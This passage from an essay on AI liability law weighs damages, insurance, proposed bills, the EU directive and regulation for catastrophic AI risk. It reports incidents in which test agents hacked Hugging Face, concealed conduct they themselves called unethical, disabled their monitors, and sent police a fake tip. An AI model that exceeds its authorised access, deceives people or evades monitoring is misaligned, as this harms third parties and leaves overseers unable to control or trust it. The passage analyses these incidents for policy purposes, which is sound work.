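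A company in the AI business may not want to sue a developer it expects to work with. Under current law, the reward for suing would also have been modest. If Hugging Face had proved $5 million of harm and shown malice, a punitive award of nine times the harm would have been $45 million. Hugging Face might have decided differently under Weil's rule, which could have offered it far more than its losses.

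Identifying the responsible company is unusually easy in this case. OpenAI built the models and ran the test, so it cannot blame a customer. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. California's hacking law applies to someone who acts "knowingly", and the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own.

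A negligence claim would avoid the question of intent. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a similar case in which a model under test creates a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

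The timing could even support a claim of recklessness. The lawsuit alleges that on July 5 OpenAI took offline a system that the agents had compromised, and that it resumed the tests two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If a jury found that OpenAI understood the danger when it resumed the tests, doing so might count as the conscious disregard of risk that punitive damages require.

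The link to a larger risk is harder to establish. The research nonprofit METR studied the incident and found that some agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning, and that they did not try to notify humans. Their behavior resembles that of the clinical trial system in Weil's example, which concealed its misconduct from its overseers. But some security researchers blame human error, saying that OpenAI had not properly isolated the test environment. On that account, the incident is better evidence about OpenAI's security than about its models' goals.

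Poor isolation would still matter for catastrophic risk, because a more dangerous model could escape in the same way. To set punitive damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a resulting catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a chance of one in 10,000 would justify $100 million in damages, while a chance of one in a million would justify only $1 million. The known facts about the breach don't clearly favour either estimate.

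### A false tip to the police

According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in the autumn that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. This would be a much weaker case for damages. Someone questioned or arrested because of such a tip might have a claim, but if officers ignored it, nobody would have suffered an injury that a court could compensate. The police would have lost some time, but American courts generally don't let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from whoever made them necessary.

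Anthropic ran the test, so it is again clear which company was behind the incident, but not whether it is legally responsible. A person who knowingly gives the police false information may commit a crime, but prosecutors cannot charge a model, and the developer may not have known what the model was doing. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

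Ramakrishnan proposes a way to close part of this gap. When a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, such as theft or deceit, courts would let the injured person take a negligence case to the jury without further proof of carelessness. Courts would also compensate some economic and emotional injuries that they now often exclude. These changes would help someone harmed by a false tip, but they would not create liability for a false tip that harmed nobody.

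Yet the tip may reveal as much about catastrophic risk as an incident that did damage. A model that contacts the authorities with invented information has acted on the outside world without permission and deceived people. Under Weil's formula, no one would receive punitive damages for this, because the formula divides them among plaintiffs in proportion to their compensation. A civil penalty payable to the state, or a duty to report such incidents to a regulator, would not require an injured plaintiff.

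### Lawsuits that ask for orders instead of damages

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face was not. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to show a loss of its own. The group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

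LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot collect under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California followed with a suit against OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company is a "public nuisance" because it endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public nuisance claim concerns harm or danger to the community, so the state does not need an injured individual. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for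 a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. In September it asked a court to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

These plaintiffs are asking courts to control what OpenAI does, which avoids the judgment-proof problem. A developer must obey an order to isolate its tests however much money it has, and the order takes effect before a catastrophe. But a judge who grants such an order has to decide which safeguards are good enough and then check that the company maintains them. A regulator would do the same work with technical staff and rules that apply to every developer.

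Making OpenAI give up its profits would have a less certain effect. If a developer knew it would lose everything it earned from a dangerous release, it would have little reason to go ahead, however large the possible harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and it is hard to say what profit, if any, the test produced. Profit also has no fixed relationship to risk, since a careless experiment might earn nothing and endanger millions of people.

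### Whether new laws secure the money to pay

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to ensure that "the creators are liable for what they build". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that former White House AI adviser David Sacks has also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that it is still unsettled who is responsible when an agent causes harm and how careful developers must be.

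Several bills are meant to settle those questions. Even if the answers were clear, a judgment-proof developer would still have too little reason to be careful, so the bills also need to ensure that somebody can pay damages. The table compares how the bills, one state law and one European directive handle this.

| Law or proposal | Who would pay | Insurance or capital requirement | Punitive damages |
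|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer, up to $1 million in civil penalties | None | None |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | The developer, or the company using the model if the developer is insolvent | None | None |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, US Senate | Developers and operators of agents that hack | None reported | None reported |
| CLAIM Act, US House draft | The developer, even if it took reasonable care | None reported | None reported |
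| ARCH Act, model state law | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model | None | None |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | The manufacturer, or in some cases its importer or representative | None, but countries may set up compensation schemes | None |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The cap applies only to penalties the state can seek under the act, so victims can still bring tort claims for their losses. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, said it focused on transparency, while an earlier bill that the governor vetoed had focused more on liability.

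The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, comes closest to dealing with judgment-proof developers. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be liable for such a defect no matter how careful they had been. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover the same damages from the "deployer", meaning whoever uses or operates the system. A court could dismiss an innocent deployer only if the developer could pay any likely judgment.

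This would work well when a poor developer supplies a rich customer. In the earlier example, a start-up with $50 million supplies a model to a bank with $300 billion. Under the AI LEAD Act, the bank would have to pay what the start-up could not, so it would have reason to test the model and to insist that the start-up carry insurance. But frontier developers are usually richer than their customers. If a hospital used a model from a developer with $100 billion, and the model caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, the hospital's assets would add almost nothing to the compensation available, and the hospital could go bankrupt because of a design fault it had no way to detect.

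The AI LEAD Act is also hard to apply to the incidents of 2026, because it requires victims of a defective design to show that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. The Hugging Face breach involved a research model that OpenAI was still testing.

Hawley's more recent bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, directly targets such breaches by making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities. This is close to a negligence rule, and victims would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. Because a company's bankruptcy doesn't protect its managers from prison, the threat of prosecution may also influence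 them even if the company could not pay a large award.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It goes further than the Hawley-Murphy bill because it would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Cases would be easier to win, but a developer still couldn't pay more than its assets. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer with $100 billion takes the same inadequate care under either rule.

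### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. It would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Customers, cloud providers and universities would be exempt.

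If one developer built a model and another modified it, victims could recover the full amount from either. The bill also covers anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases its models. A parent company that managed its subsidiary's AI work would be liable even if it kept its money out of the subsidiary. The rule might also reach founders who make such decisions, much as LoPucki's proposal would. Passive investors and lenders would not be liable.

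These provisions would secure more money, but not enough to cover the largest harms. If two developers with $100 billion each had contributed to a model that caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, victims could recover at most $200 billion, and neither developer would have more than its own $100 billion at stake. The Future of Life Institute expects strict liability to provide a "powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. But its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harms too large for any victim, customer or insurer to absorb. If a developer cannot absorb them either, strict liability will not give it the full incentive to prevent them.

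The ARCH Act would work best for harms between $1 billion and roughly what the developer owns. For a company with $200 billion, that range includes many disasters. But the act would do little about near misses, because it creates no liability until a catastrophe has happened. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face breach would meet its thresholds. A developer whose agents repeatedly attacked other companies would face only existing law until one of the attacks did enough damage to meet them.

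### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. A developer will be strictly liable if a defect in its model kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective when its technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove.

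If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue its importer or authorised representative inside the EU. This helps when a foreign developer's home courts might not enforce a European judgment, although a representative may have few assets. The directive also removes an older provision that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more.

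The directive does not require developers to carry insurance or hold capital. When a liable company is insolvent, countries may compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money. Each country chooses how to fund its scheme. Charging developers in proportion to their risk could encourage care before an accident, but charging them all the same amount would repeat the mistake of Michigan's fuel tank fund.

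Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. The directive also compensates only actual harm, which means a developer owes nothing under it for a near miss.

### Shields against liability

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for safety measures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

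The public may lose less than it seems by releasing a judgment-proof developer from liability, because liability was inducing too little care. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer with $100 billion would accept a certificate that removed all liability for the catastrophe but required $1.6 billion of care, just as it would comply with a negligence standard set at that level. The risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

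The certifier could not demand much more. If it required the ideal $3.0 billion, the developer would refuse the certificate and accept the liability. A developer will accept a voluntary shield only if the required care costs it no more than the liability the shield removes. The judgment-proof problem reduces the liability a developer expects to pay, so it also limits what the certifier can require. A legislature could avoid this limit by making certification compulsory.

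Van der Merwe and colleagues think it would be a bad idea to give frontier AI a broad, unconditional liability shield like Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They are more open to shields that apply only to companies that meet certain standards, but warn that such companies would have less reason to exceed them. This could lock in safety practices while researchers still understand little about which ones work.

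### When disclosure becomes evidence

The incidents also exposed a conflict between holding developers liable and learning from their failures, because OpenAI's openness made LASST's and California's suits easier to write. Much of LASST's account of the Hugging Face breach comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August and from METR's independent report on the same incident. California's complaint also draws on OpenAI's findings, including that agents the company used internally could disable the systems that monitored them.

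California accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. In August, Iowa's attorney general had led a coalition of 15 states demanding more transparency from OpenAI. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with the California attorney general's office. Both sides are acting as one would expect, since a document that helps engineers prevent another breach could also help a plaintiff win a case over an earlier one.

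Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. If it reports the incident, it expects to pay $20 million in lawsuits. If it says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that the incident will become public anyway, in which case the developer pays the $20 million and a penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if that penalty exceeds $180 million, which is far above SB 53's limit of $1 million.

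In October the federal government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate late notification. But in November its officials advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents, for 12 months and possibly longer. An unnamed official told Eastland (*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, 2026) that the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

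The advice concerns action by federal agencies and does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting at which officials gave the advice. A developer that reports an incident to the federal government may therefore still be giving evidence to plaintiffs, unless the government keeps the report confidential. If it does, victims might never learn that they had a claim. Confidentiality would reduce near-miss awards most, because the public may not notice an incident that did little damage.

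Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the conflict. A legislature could require developers to investigate and record risks, so that they could not choose to remain ignorant. It could also direct courts to treat a thorough investigation as evidence of reasonable care, or use strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a developer owes compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, so an internal warning helps the plaintiff less, though the warning could still support punitive damages.

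Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that government agencies or independent experts need the power to investigate models. Society relies on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models, so a legal system that discourages them from looking can make those risks worse, and Ramakrishnan argues that no change to tort doctrine would fully fix this.

### Shavell's four factors

The choice between liability and regulation is an old problem in economics. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared the two using four factors:

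- **Knowledge.** If firms know more than the government about the risks and costs of what they do, liability is better because it leaves the decisions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a firm's assets, regulation is better because a firm must follow safety rules whatever it owns.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** If victims are scattered, the harm appears late or its source is hard to trace, regulation is better because it does not depend on anyone suing.
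- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper because the courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must check firms that would never have caused any.

For most everyday accidents, these factors favour liability. A cyclist, for example, knows more about the road than any official and can usually pay for a broken window. For catastrophic AI risk, the second and third factors strongly favour regulation. Courts may not even take everything a developer owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. The Hugging Face breach shows that a developer can escape a claim for damages even when the victim is easy to identify and knows who was responsible.

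Administrative cost matters less than usual here. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and even $1 billion a year spent on inspecting them would be small compared with an expected harm of $10 billion. The best argument for liability is therefore that developers understand their models far better than officials do, and what they know changes every few months.

Even so, a regulator's mistakes may do less damage than the judgment-proof problem. In the trillion-dollar example, the ideal level of care is $3.0 billion. If a regulator required half or twice that amount, care and expected harm would together cost society about $6.0 billion. Under liability alone, the total would be $10.7 billion, because the developer with $100 billion takes so little care.

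This comparison assumes that the required care reduces the risk. If the regulator made the developer spend $3.0 billion on paperwork that didn't, the total would rise to $13.7 billion. The rule also needs a serious penalty. Even with liability in place, the developer would save about $1.4 billion by ignoring a requirement to take ideal care, so a $1 million fine would have no effect. The power to block the release would be much more effective, because it would cost the developer all the income from the model.

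Anthropic has proposed a power of this kind. Its draft federal bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage (Ghaffary 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The power could be hard to use because the danger must be imminent, and the evidence before a release may show only a small chance of a very large disaster.

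In another 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that liability and regulation together can work better than either alone. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them. Liability can then lead the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the standard can be lower than it would be without liability. This works well for accidents that AI developers can pay for, but liability adds less to the standard the further the possible harm exceeds their assets.

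### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view of tort law. They would probably prefer regulation if forced to choose, and they see liability as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. They would keep lawsuits alongside regulation because courts can judge each case on its facts when rules have fallen behind the technology, and because companies may find it harder to influence many state courts than one federal agency. A company that breaks a safety rule risks paying damages as well as a fine, because courts treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence.

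Van der Merwe and colleagues also see a problem with relying on each developer's own judgment of risk. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models but estimate the danger differently. The one with the lowest estimate expects to pay the least in damages, so it has the most reason to release its model widely. Liability could then put the most overconfident company in the lead, even if every company could pay in full. They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction and pays too much. They would use regulation to require certain precautions from every developer, whatever it believed about its own model.

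Weil replied that AI governance should rely mainly on liability, with other policies filling its gaps. Prescriptive rules require an agency to know which precautions are worth their cost, and the agency knows less about frontier AI than the companies do. Some rules will be too strict and others too lax, so regulation may hold back more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes will usually adopt a clearly worthwhile precaution without being ordered to.

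Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage innovation, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but capture only part of the benefit they create. Weil answers that the government can reward beneficial research directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting developers impose risks on the public would be a poorly targeted subsidy, since a reckless company would receive more of it than a careful one.

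Weil's argument is strong for harms that developers can pay for. For larger harms, the claim that developers would adopt worthwhile precautions on their own depends on near-miss awards or compulsory insurance, which would make them expect to pay. None of the measures in the table is known to include either. The administration's preference for existing liability law therefore leaves out the parts of Weil's proposal that deal with catastrophes.

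Weil also accepts that liability is not enough on its own in some cases. A developer may be unable to protect its models against hackers working for a foreign government, however much it would owe if they succeeded, so Weil would support security rules together with direct government help. If a government took over AI development, private lawsuits would be much less effective, although so would most regulation.

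Weil's proposed insurance requirement would also restrain developers that underestimate their own risk. Such a developer would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it or find investors willing to put up enough capital, and if it could do neither, it could not release the model. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, and in practice it would work much like a licence. The remaining disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is largely about who should set the conditions. An insurer would have its own money at stake, but only up to its policy limit, while a public agency could consider the whole harm but would not have to pay for its mistakes.
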